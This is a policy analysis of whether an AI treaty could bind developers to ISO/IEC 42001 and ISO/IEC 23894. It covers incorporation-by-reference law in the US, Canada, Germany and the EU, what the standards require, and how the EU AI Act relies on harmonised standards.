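US federal agencies often make a private standard binding by naming it in a regulation, a practice called incorporation by reference. Under Part 51 of Title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), an incorporation covers only the edition that the Director of the Federal Register approved: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." The agency must give the standard's title, date, edition and identification number, a requirement still in force in August 2026 according to the eCFR's *What is the proper language of incorporation?*.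 To adopt a newer edition, the agency must publish a notice, amend its regulation and file a copy of the new text.

An American AI regulator therefore could not simply copy a treaty clause that said "latest edition of ISO/IEC 42001". When a new edition came out, the treaty would require the United States to comply with it while American regulations still required the old one. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, the United States could not use its own rules as an excuse.

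The gap could last a long time. *Incorporation by Reference* (2014), in which the Office of the Federal Register revised Part 51, reports one commenter's claim that two-thirds of the standards incorporated in federal regulations dated from 1995 or earlier. The office did not confirm the figure, but replied that it had no power to amend another agency's regulations or to decide that a newer edition served the same purpose. The commenter also suggested that approvals should expire, or that agencies should certify each year that the standards were still available. The office had tried annual approval from 1979 to 1982 and dropped it as neither practical nor efficient. Yearly reapproval of AI standards could run into the same problems.

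Part 51 restricts agencies but not Congress, which has sometimes passed statutes that follow outside law as it changes. *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law and the Constitutional Regulation of Federal Lawmaking* (Larkin, 2015) examines the Lacey Act, which makes it a crime to trade in wildlife or plants taken in breach of foreign law. A foreign government can therefore change what counts as a crime in the United States. Larkin considers how such delegation fits the Constitution's rules on how Congress passes laws and who may appoint federal officials. An AI treaty that delegated to a standards committee in this way could raise the same questions.

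### NRDC v. EPA

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires states to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its parties meet every year to settle details. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), an environmental group asked the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, to enforce decisions the parties had made at those meetings.

The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil before planting. Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except "to the extent that the Parties decide to permit" for uses they agree to be critical. In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses, of which up to 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also decided that each country should take its available stocks into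 account. An earlier decision permitted new production only if stocks were insufficient and users had taken every feasible step to reduce their need for the pesticide.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full 7,659 tonnes of new production. It did not reduce the amount to account for the national stockpile, which seemed to be at least as large as the whole critical-use allowance, and it let other users draw on the stockpile too. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) argued that this broke the parties' decisions. Congress had told the EPA to grant exemptions only as far as they were consistent with the Protocol, and the Protocol left the parties to decide the exemption. NRDC therefore read the parties' decisions as limiting the EPA's authority under American law.

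The court disagreed. It held that the decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. If they were law, the court reasoned, Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's consent. Either would raise serious constitutional problems, which the court avoided by reading the Protocol and the Act as creating a continuing political commitment that states enforce through negotiation.

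The court also relied on the Protocol's text. Nothing in the Protocol suggested that later decisions would bind domestic courts. The exemption clause was an "agreement to agree", and the decisions filled gaps in the treaty rather than interpreting unclear language. The judges imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, followed by a meeting at which the three countries agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. They wrote that nobody would think this had changed American law. They also noted that the other parties had met again after the EPA issued its rule without complaining about it.

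The constitutional passage drew most of the attention. Within days, the Opinio Juris blog post *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) remarked on how taken everyone seemed to be with it. But the court only chose a reading that let it avoid deciding whether such a delegation is unconstitutional. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited" and stressed that it left open whether American courts must follow the judgments of an international tribunal.

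Even on that narrow reading, the precedent counts against a dynamic reference. Governments adopted the methyl bromide decisions by consensus under a treaty that the Senate had approved, whereas new editions of an ISO standard come from a committee on which the US government has no vote. Supporters could answer that "the latest edition of ISO/IEC 42001" is more definite than an agreement to agree, since anyone can identify the document. That would help with the textual part of the reasoning, but the worry about delegation would be greater than it was for the methyl bromide decisions.

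A list of approved standards kept by the Conference of the Parties would face a similar difficulty, because adding an edition to it would closely resemble a decision under the Montreal Protocol. Congress can help by writing the treaty's updates into a statute. The Clean Air Act already defines the Protocol to include later "adjustments", which are formal changes that take effect without ratification. Both sides in the case agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not have to rule on whether that dynamic definition is valid.

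Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide itself, telling the EPA to follow a phase-out schedule no stricter than the Protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998". The statute therefore contains both a dynamic and a static reference to the same treaty, and Congress chose the static one for a pesticide that many American farmers relied on. It might well choose a static reference for AI standards too.

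### Canada allows what the American rules forbid

Canada's Parliament settled this question for federal regulations in 2015, when it amended the Statutory Instruments Act. A power to make regulations now includes the power to incorporate a document as it stands on a particular date or "as it is amended from time to time". Canadian lawyers call the second kind ambulatory incorporation. A Canadian regulator could therefore require compliance with the latest edition of ISO/IEC 42001 without amending the regulation each time the standard changes. The Act is stricter about documents the regulator has written itself, since ambulatory incorporation would let the regulator change the law without following the normal steps for making regulations.

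The regulator must make sure that the document is accessible, and nobody can be punished for a breach that depends on a document they could not access. The regulator also keeps the power to delete the reference. By Dorf's measure, this is a mild form of delegation. If Canada used it to carry out an AI treaty, only the treaty would make it hard to reverse.

German lawyers are warier, and the prevailing view among them is that a binding dynamic reference to a private body's standards is unconstitutional because the lawmaker gives up control over the law's content. German statutes commonly require people to follow "the generally accepted rules of technology" instead, and courts treat standards from bodies such as DIN as evidence of what those rules are. Anyone can try to show that a standard is out of date. This arrangement is close to a presumption of conformity, so a German government might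 find an optional dynamic reference much easier to accept than a mandatory one.

### Who is allowed to read the standard?

ISO and IEC hold the copyright in their standards and sell them. They say a regulator needs no copyright permission for a law that only cites a standard, because the law does not reproduce it. People who want to know what the law requires may therefore have to pay a private organisation to find out.

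In the United States, an incorporated standard has to be "reasonably available" to the people it affects. When the Office of the Federal Register revised its rules in 2014, campaigners asked it to define this as free and online. The office refused because it thought this would make it harder for agencies to use private standards, and that it could not write rules that might strip those standards of copyright. Instead, it required agencies to summarise each standard and explain how to get it. Standards bodies told the office that sales fund their work, while one commenter put the cost of obtaining incorporated material at several thousand dollars a year. Commenters also complained that standards refer to further standards, but the office said it reviews only those that a regulation incorporates directly.

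American courts have moved some way towards free access. *Incorporation by Reference* (Bremer, 2013) describes how Peter Veeck bought a model building code that two small towns had adopted as law and posted it on his website about north Texas. A federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that the code had entered the public domain as the law of those towns. But the court confined its ruling to model codes written for adoption as legislation, and Bremer notes that other courts had upheld copyright in works that regulations merely cited. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit went further in a case brought by the standards body ASTM and others. It held that fair use allowed the non-profit group Public.Resource.Org to post standards incorporated in law for non-commercial use, although the standards remain under copyright.

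The EU's Court of Justice considered ISO standards in Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd (2022). An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may give off, and requires laboratories to measure them using ISO standards, which it cites by number without a date. A Dutch foundation against youth smoking argued that the results were far too low. Cigarette filters have tiny holes that let in air during the machine test, but smokers cover many of them with their fingers and lips. The EU had never published the ISO standards in its Official Journal.

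The Court held that the directive was valid and required the ISO methods. The methods bound companies as long as they could get the official text through their national standards bodies, but a standard that EU legislation makes compulsory binds the general public only if the EU has published it in the Official Journal. The Dutch court might therefore have to judge the foundation's complaint using some other method suited to the way people actually smoke. The foundation had also objected that the tobacco industry helped write the standards, but the Court did not consider that enough to make the reference invalid. This is relevant to AI because developers' own experts are likely to help write the tests.

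If the EU joined an AI treaty with a mandatory dynamic reference, it would probably have to publish each new edition of the standard before it could rely on it against the public. If an edition were not published, a frontier developer with a copy would still have to meet it, but a campaign group could argue that a court should judge the developer's model by a different test.

In Public.Resource.Org (2024), the same American group and an Irish one, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel. The Commission refused because of copyright, and the EU's lower court agreed. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, including the presumption of conformity, and that the public therefore had an overriding interest in seeing them. The Court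 did not decide whether standards can be copyrighted, and its reasoning concerns standards that the Commission requests and lists under EU law. The judgment does not give anyone a right to free copies of ISO/IEC 42001 just because a treaty mentions it.

Treaty negotiators would need permission from ISO and IEC to give the public access to the standard. For a static reference, they could pay once for access to an existing edition, but a dynamic reference would require a licence that also covered future editions. They should negotiate that licence before the treaty makes the standard compulsory, because afterwards the parties would depend on a text whose owners could set the price.

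## What do ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 require, and how mature are they?

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology – Artificial intelligence – Management system* (2023), applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services involving AI. As a management system standard, it sets rules for how an organisation runs its AI work, not for how well an AI model must perform. A hospital that uses a chatbot and the company that trained the underlying model would work through the same clauses. The requirements fill about a dozen pages, and most of the rest is advice on carrying them out, so the text that negotiators would have to license is short.

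### Clauses 4 to 10

ISO's management system standards, including ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, share one structure, with the same clause numbers and headings and much of the same wording. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) links this structure to the plan-do-check-act cycle, in which an organisation plans its work, does it, checks the results and corrects what went wrong.

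| Stage | Clause | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4. Context | Work out its role, whose expectations matter and which activities the system covers |
| Plan | 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| Plan | 6. Planning | Set risk criteria and AI objectives, and plan the risk and impact assessments |
| Plan | 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and records |
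| Do | 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and put the chosen safeguards into effect |
| Check | 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and report to top management |
| Act | 10. Improvement | Correct failures, remove their causes and keep improving |

The structure that ISO/IEC 42001 shares with ISO 9001 saves work for a company that already has an ISO 9001 system. It also includes requirements that have little to do with AI, such as the clause 4 requirement that every organisation determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. Under a dynamic reference, a change to ISO's template for management system standards could create a new treaty duty for AI developers.

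Clause 6 contains most of the substance. In the risk assessment, the organisation identifies what could happen, estimates how likely and serious it would be, and compares the result with its own risk criteria. It then decides how to treat the risks that need attention. In a separate impact assessment, the organisation considers the effects on individuals, groups and societies, and it uses the results in the risk assessment.

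Clause 8 requires the organisation to repeat this work at planned intervals and when something significant changes, which would surely include the arrival of a new generation of models. A treaty that froze the 2023 edition would therefore still require developers to assess models unforeseen in 2023. In this respect a management system standard stays useful longer than a standard for gas cylinders, because the duty to reassess doesn't depend on what its drafters knew.

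### How much risk is acceptable?

Clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to establish criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks", but the standard does not supply any.

Two companies can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 while accepting different levels of risk. Suppose each plans to sell a medical chatbot and gives the risk of harmful advice a score of 12, multiplying a likelihood of 3 by a severity of 4, both on a scale of one to five. The first company accepts scores up to 10, so it adds a review by a doctor before the advice reaches the patient. The second accepts scores up to 15, so it records the risk and launches. An auditor could object if the second company ignored its own limit, but not simply because 15 seems too high. Even the first company's managers may accept whatever risk remains after adding the review, as long as they formally approve it.

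As Dhiman points out, ISO/IEC 42001 leaves context, contracts or law to define which risks are high or unacceptable. A treaty could define them. The standard requires the AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so if the treaty and national law set a limit on risk, each developer's management system would have to include that limit. But a treaty that only required conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 would let each developer set its own limit, whichever edition the treaty named.

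The organisation also decides which of its activities its AI management system covers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced an accredited certificate in November 2024 that covered four named services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. This is not improper, since customers can see what the certificate covers, but a frontier developer could likewise certify one commercial product and leave its unreleased models outside the system. The sample clause "Each developer's AI management system shall conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023" would not prevent this, because it applies only to the system, and the developer decides what the system includes. Negotiators would have to state in the treaty which models the system must cover.

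### The 38 controls, and what an auditor checks

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine objectives. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a policy, a procedure or a technical device. The objectives cover AI policy, internal responsibilities, resources, impact assessment, the AI system life cycle, data, information for users and others, the use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers.

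An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It works out which controls it needs to address its risks, compares them with the annex and writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. A company that only buys finished AI tools, for example, might exclude controls on preparing training data. Organisations can also add their own controls. The statement would probably be the most useful document for an inspector, but the standard doesn't require the organisation to publish it.

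Clause 5.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to establish an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose and provides a framework for its AI objectives. The policy must also commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and improving its management system. The organisation must put the policy in writing, communicate it to staff and make it available to outsiders "as appropriate".

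An auditor visiting a developer would probably ask for the policy, check who approved it and look for the two commitments. She might then trace one of the company's objectives, such as halving the number of harmful answers, back to the policy. She could ask a few engineers what the policy means for their work, and ask managers when they last reviewed it. If the policy requires a security team to test every model before release, she could pick a recent release and ask for the test report. A missing report would be a nonconformity, and the company would have to correct it and deal with the cause.

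The auditor checks the company against a policy the company wrote itself. If that policy allowed a release after one day of testing, the auditor would look for evidence of one day of testing. Other controls cover testing in more detail, but they also leave the developer to define its tests and criteria. This kind of audit is a good way to catch a company that breaks its own rules, but it is much less effective against one that sets itself easy rules and follows them.

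### ISO/IEC 23894 only recommends

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management*, came out in February 2023, ten months before ISO/IEC 42001. As its title indicates, this companion standard on risk offers guidance rather than the firmer rules a negotiator might want.

ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000:2018, ISO's general guide to risk management, which sets out principles, a framework for building risk management into an organisation and a process for assessing and treating risks. According to the scope reproduced by AI Standards Hub, a database of AI standards, ISO/IEC 23894 follows the clause structure of ISO 31000:2018, refers to the matching clauses and adds AI-specific guidance where there is any. A developer therefore needs both documents, and a treaty that cited only ISO/IEC 23894 would leave out the general guidance.

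A treaty clause saying that developers "shall conform to ISO/IEC 23894:2023" would be hard to enforce, because the standard gives guidance rather than requirements. An auditor can record a failure when a company doesn't consult outside experts as a standard requires. But if the standard only recommends consultation, a company that considered it and decided against it has arguably followed the guidance. ISO/IEC also state that any organisation can customise the guidance to its own context, so a developer could defend almost any departure. Of the wordings that IMO recommends, "taking into account" fits this standard better than declaring it mandatory. A treaty could also require developers to explain where and why they depart from the guidance.

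ISO/IEC 23894 doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable either, and leaves the criteria to the organisation. A note in ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to it and to ISO/IEC 38507, a standard on the governance of AI, for help in deciding how much risk to take, but a developer that follows these references still has to set the limit itself.

### Standards that depend on other standards

SC 42 has written several other documents that an AI treaty would involve, whether or not it mentioned them.

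| Document | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | July 2022 | Defines AI terms and concepts |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | 2024 | Describes how people can keep or regain control of automated AI systems |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | May 2025 | Gives guidance on AI system impact assessments |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | July 2025 | Sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 |
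| ISO/IEC 42119 series | In stages | Deals with testing AI systems |

ISO and IEC publish a technical specification ("TS") when a subject is still developing or lacks enough agreement for a full standard. The document on control has this lesser status, as do some parts of the testing series, including the overview. SC 42 plans most of the other parts as full standards.

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 has one normative reference (a document whose contents count as part of the standard's requirements), the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989:2022. The reference is dated, so by ISO and IEC convention later amendments to the vocabulary do not apply. The 2022 edition came out four months before ChatGPT, and SC 42 has been updating it since. SC 42 mentioned amendments for generative AI in its *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024). The *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) show that an editor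 was working on a first amendment and that experts planned to examine the whole document before its formal review in 2027. DIN dates the start of a second amendment to October 2025. Under ISO and IEC rules, a third set of changes would require a new edition.

A treaty that froze ISO/IEC 42001:2023 would also freeze the definitions in the 2022 vocabulary, which could lead to disputes. The vocabulary describes an AI system as producing outputs for "human-defined objectives", so a developer might argue that an agent which sets many of its own goals falls outside the definition. The argument is weak, since a person usually gives the agent its first instruction.

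A dynamic reference would not fix this, because the latest edition of ISO/IEC 42001 is still the 2023 one, which relies on the 2022 vocabulary. Newer definitions would become part of the standard only when SC 42 changed ISO/IEC 42001 itself, so a treaty could follow every edition and still depend on superseded terms. SC 42 also took the standard's definition of data quality from a draft of ISO/IEC 5259-1, whose final version it published later. If the two versions differ, the draft wording remains part of ISO/IEC 42001:2023.

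ISO/IEC 23894 is more exposed to changes in other standards, since it follows ISO 31000 clause by clause. DIN lists ISO 31000 (2018) and ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) among the German version's references, along with guides on social responsibility and privacy. If ISO reorganised ISO 31000 in a new edition, ISO/IEC 23894:2023 would still refer to the old clauses. A treaty that required developers to use the latest edition of each would then give them two documents that no longer matched.

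The conditions for auditing against ISO/IEC 42001 changed in July 2025, although the standard's text did not. ISO/IEC 42006 was published that month, and ISO (2025) describes it as an AI-specific supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems. AWS and others had obtained certificates before certifiers had this international standard for AI audits. If a treaty accepts certificates as evidence, its drafters should therefore specify which rules certifiers must follow, and decide separately whether to freeze those rules too.

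### The same text under two dates

In March 2026, CEN, one of the European standards organisations, approved EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. It is the text of ISO/IEC 42001:2023 with a European cover and foreword. According to the endorsement notice, CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC approved the text "without any modification". Standards bodies in 34 countries had until September 2026 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. DIN dates the German version August 2026. BSI, the British standards body, recommends its *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) over the ISO edition for organisations operating in or with the UK. These adoptions do not settle whether the EU accepts the standard as proof of compliance with its AI law.

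So a company certified to the "2026" standard has met the same requirements as one certified to the "2023" standard. A reader who compared only the years would think that a treaty citing ISO/IEC 42001:2023 was already out of date. Specialists can also get the year wrong. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) refers in its heading to both "ISO 42001:2024" and "ISO 42001:2023", although ISO and IEC never published a 2024 edition.

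The confusion is harmless while the texts are identical, but it would matter after a revision. CEN took 27 months to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and, as CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024) shows, 12 months to adopt ISO/IEC 23894. If CEN took as long to adopt a second edition of ISO/IEC 42001 as it did the first, a treaty that required "the latest edition" would bind European developers to the new ISO text while their national standards bodies were still selling the old one. Drafters who want a static reference could avoid this by writing "ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (first edition), or a national or regional standard with identical requirements". For a dynamic reference, they should state that ISO and IEC's publication date counts.

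### SC 42's programme and China's part in it

According to the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), SC 42 had published 40 documents by September 2025 and was working on 61 more, up from 32 and 44 a year earlier. Seventy-five national bodies took part, 49 of them as participating members (P-members). Because more documents were in progress than published, a treaty that referred only to the standards already published would leave out much of what SC 42 intends to write about AI.

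New projects in the 2025 plan covered risks in generative AI, the quality of generated data, the reporting of AI incidents and the implementation of ISO/IEC 42001. Work on AI agents was less advanced. The data group expected to look at data management for agentic AI within 12 months, and the applications group hoped to identify possible projects on agents within 36 months. The computational methods group placed a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence) five or more years away.

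The testing series has a similar timetable. SC 42 planned to take up to 36 months to cover machine learning systems that do not keep learning during use, and five years or more to cover those that do. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 says that systems that keep learning need special consideration because their behaviour changes during use. Organisations have had to manage that risk since 2023, but may not get an international document on testing for it until the 2030s. In October 2024 SC 42 also supported nine-month extensions for its document on verifying AI systems, to July 2026, and for a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities, to April 2027.

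China plays a large part in this work, though its exact share is unclear. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese market regulator's count of 29 general standards on subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. China has also worked with other countries on a guide to the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models. The regulator calls it the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. People's Daily's *我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026) gives the guide's title, which translates as guidance on addressing generative AI risks. If it remains guidance, a treaty would be as hard-pressed to make it binding as it would be with ISO/IEC 23894.

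Fu (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, cites one finished standard as an example, ISO/IEC 5259-4:2024 on data quality. A Chinese standards official says European bodies have adopted it as an important technical reference for assessing compliance.

These are a government's own figures, and leading the development of a standard can mean anything from proposing it to doing most of the drafting. SC 42's records suggest a more modest role for China. In the 2025 plan, a Chinese expert leads one of the five main working groups, while Americans serve as committee chair and committee manager and lead the group on data. Chinese experts received two of the 27 editing posts that SC 42 renewed in October 2024, including one for the document on controllability. That list covers only renewals, so it probably understates China's share.

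The same meeting shows the risk a dynamic reference could pose to a government that dislikes SC 42's direction. The British and American bodies objected to a ballot on a new standard for describing machine learning models, with a Chinese expert as its proposed editor. SC 42 asked for the ballot anyway, and its plan a year later included model description among its new areas of work. The dispute may have been quite technical, and opening a project is far from adopting a standard, but it shows that the American body can lose even at the start of a project. For a treaty that needs both the United States and China, SC 42 has the advantage of already including experts from both countries, but neither government could be sure of getting the text it wanted.

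### How mature are they?

A standard is easier to trust when it has held up through revision, gives auditors something definite to check, has attracted users and has changed what they do. Stable terminology also helps, but the vocabulary that ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 rely on is still changing.

Both standards are first editions. ISO/IEC 27001, by contrast, has been through several, so organisations and auditors know how its committee handles a revision. For the near future, static and dynamic references to ISO/IEC 42001 may differ little in practice, because the 2023 edition will remain the latest until SC 42 publishes another. In the 2025 plan, the group responsible for SC 42's foundational standards expected only to assess possible revisions within 36 months. If it decided in 2028 to revise ISO/IEC 42001 and took the 36 months that the rules normally allow, a second edition would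 arrive in about 2031, though SC 42 could start sooner.

ISO/IEC 42001 has come furthest in certification. According to Dhiman, certificates usually last three years, with a surveillance audit every year. AWS reported that it passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, which means the auditors found that it runs its management system as the standard requires. A government can't learn from this result how often the four services make mistakes. ISO/IEC 23894 has no comparable practice because it contains nothing to certify.

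Uptake is hard to measure. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's survey of certificates issued for its management system standards, gives figures for 16 standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. It lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and 1,474,118 for ISO 9001. It also puts ISO 9001 at 837,978 a year earlier. A decades-old standard is unlikely to have grown by 76% in a year, so the counting method probably changed. Negotiators who want to know how many frontier developers hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and for which models, would do better to ask the developers.

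Lawmakers have little experience of relying on ISO/IEC 42001. As Dhiman recounts, Colorado's original AI law let companies base a defence on following either that standard or the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026.

The case for ISO/IEC 42001 is weakest on evidence that it works. There seems to be no published study that compares AI incidents at certified and uncertified companies, or at the same company before and after certification. Dhiman's article, like much of the writing on the standard, compares documents. The lack of studies does not mean the standard is ineffective, since the first major cloud provider's certificate is barely two years old and companies do not yet report incidents in a common form. But a government that made the standard compulsory now would be relying on the general reputation of management systems, not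 on results from AI. The parties could start to collect those results by requiring certified developers to report incidents, without waiting for SC 42 to finish its own document on this.

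## What happened when the EU tied binding AI law to standards?

The EU's AI Act, a binding law in force since August 2024, relies on standards to supply the technical detail of its duties. An AI treaty that referred to standards would attempt something similar, so the EU's experience is the best practical test so far. CEN's approval of ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026 made it a European standard, but meeting it does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act.

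Most of the Act's detailed duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device. Dhiman notes that these duties depend on selling or using a system, not on how well an organisation manages itself. Providers must control risks and data quality, keep logs, allow for human oversight and run a quality management system. The Act states what each measure must achieve and leaves most of the method to standards. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, traces this split between law and standards in the EU back to 1985.

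### From a request to a presumption

Article 40 of the Act gives legal effect to a harmonised standard only at the end of a fixed procedure:

1. The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request that names the legal requirements the standard should cover.
2. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the standard. Commission officials attend its meetings to point out problems, but do not draft.
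3. National standards bodies comment and vote on the text.
4. The Commission assesses the published standard against the Act.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's number, year and title in the EU's Official Journal.

Meeting the standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the fifth step, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The standard remains optional.

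So far, one AI standard has completed all five steps. National bodies approved EN 18286:2026, on quality management, in June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC published it in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. Providers that followed the standard had the legal benefit only from that date.

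Article 40, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also limits the presumption, which applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes the quality management standard as aimed at Article 17 of the Act. A provider that meets it must therefore show separately that, for example, its training data and human oversight are good enough.

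This is an indirect reference in which each entry has a date. If CEN and CENELEC published a second edition of EN 18286 in 2029, only the 2026 edition would give a presumption of conformity until the Commission listed the new one. A provider that switched early to a better method could lose that presumption if the method did not meet the old text. The Commission can also refuse to list a standard, list it with restrictions, or remove it later. Under the EU's general regulation on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard.

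### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The Commission prefers to use international standards where they fit the law, and adopting SC 42's work would have saved time. In 2023, the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), compared the proposed Act with the standards then available. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela et al., 2023) found that the international standards only partly covered the Act's requirements.

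According to a later brief, the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the main gap is that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

The AI Act and ISO's risk management standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, on which ISO/IEC 23894 is based, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's objectives. That effect can be positive, such as higher sales than expected. The AI Act defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, which excludes positive effects.

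A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might find that the software wrongly marks down some older people. If the company starts from its own objectives, it will ask how likely a lawsuit is, how many customers it might lose and what a fix would cost, and it could reasonably conclude that the risk is low. The Act requires it to start from the harm to applicants who lose the chance of a job, which is the same whether or not anyone sues.

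Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must assess effects on individuals and society, and may make fairness one of its objectives. But the organisation sets its own criteria for weighing those effects, whereas the JRC wanted standards that give priority to the risks to people.

Guide 51, the ISO and IEC guide to writing product safety standards, defines risk in almost the same way as the AI Act, so this is not simply a dispute between Europe and ISO. The AI management standards come from a different tradition, which ISO developed to help organisations run themselves. The JRC therefore suggested that the drafters of European AI standards use existing product safety standards as a model.

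The JRC also objected that the international standards often dealt with the organisation rather than its product, and that they did not cover many modern systems, including those based on generative AI. Documents that only give guidance, such as ISO/IEC 23894, also cannot support a presumption of conformity. However, the JRC thought that the new standards could cite some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

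JTC 21 chose to write the most important standards itself. In 2024 it declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Around the same time, it took on the quality management standard as a new project.

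An AI treaty would probably run into the same mismatch. Governments would negotiate it to protect the public from dangerous models, not to help developers meet their objectives, so a reference to ISO/IEC 42001 alone would give the treaty the wrong definition of risk. Drafters could reduce the problem by defining risk in the treaty itself.

### What the European standards add

Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 is about how an organisation works. iTeh's catalogue entry for the draft, *prEN 18286*, lists an annex that matches the two standards to each other. But EN 18286 follows Article 17 of the Act, which requires a provider to have procedures for designing and testing its systems, managing data, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Unlike a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a provider cannot leave a high-risk system that it sells in the EU out of these procedures.

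The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, supports Article 9 and is meant to fill the biggest gap the JRC found. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith et al., 2026) reports that the draft requires providers to consider a system's autonomy, and how far its behaviour adapts during use, when they identify its risks. The JRC had asked for a standard under which providers use tests, with suitable measures and thresholds, to show that their safeguards work.

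Even these standards may set few fixed limits. The JRC accepted that no general standard could set an accuracy threshold for every high-risk system, and asked instead for rules on how providers choose and justify their thresholds. That is still stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, because providers must justify their choice in terms of harm to people. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice in AI governance. Deciding how much harm to people's rights is acceptable is a much more political task, and a technical committee is poorly placed to do it.

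The main documents, as Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed them in July 2026, are:

| Document | Subject | Article of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 |
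| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 |

Only EN 18286 is finished. The others were still in development in late October 2026, the date of the latest official update.

The numbering of the parts of prEN 18229 has changed. In January 2026, part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July, part 2 covered transparency.

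The drafts also lag behind developments in AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. Nannini and colleagues note that security researchers have published detailed surveys of attacks on agents, but too late for the drafting of prEN 18282, whose working text did not yet reflect them.

### The missed deadlines

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025) records that they missed this deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

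JTC 21 had trouble partly because it started writing standards before the law was final. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, more than a year after the first request, and the text could still change while the committee worked. The JRC also reported in 2024 that the committee often struggled to agree on which new projects to start and what they should cover. It had more to agree on because it was writing its own standards instead of adopting ISO's.

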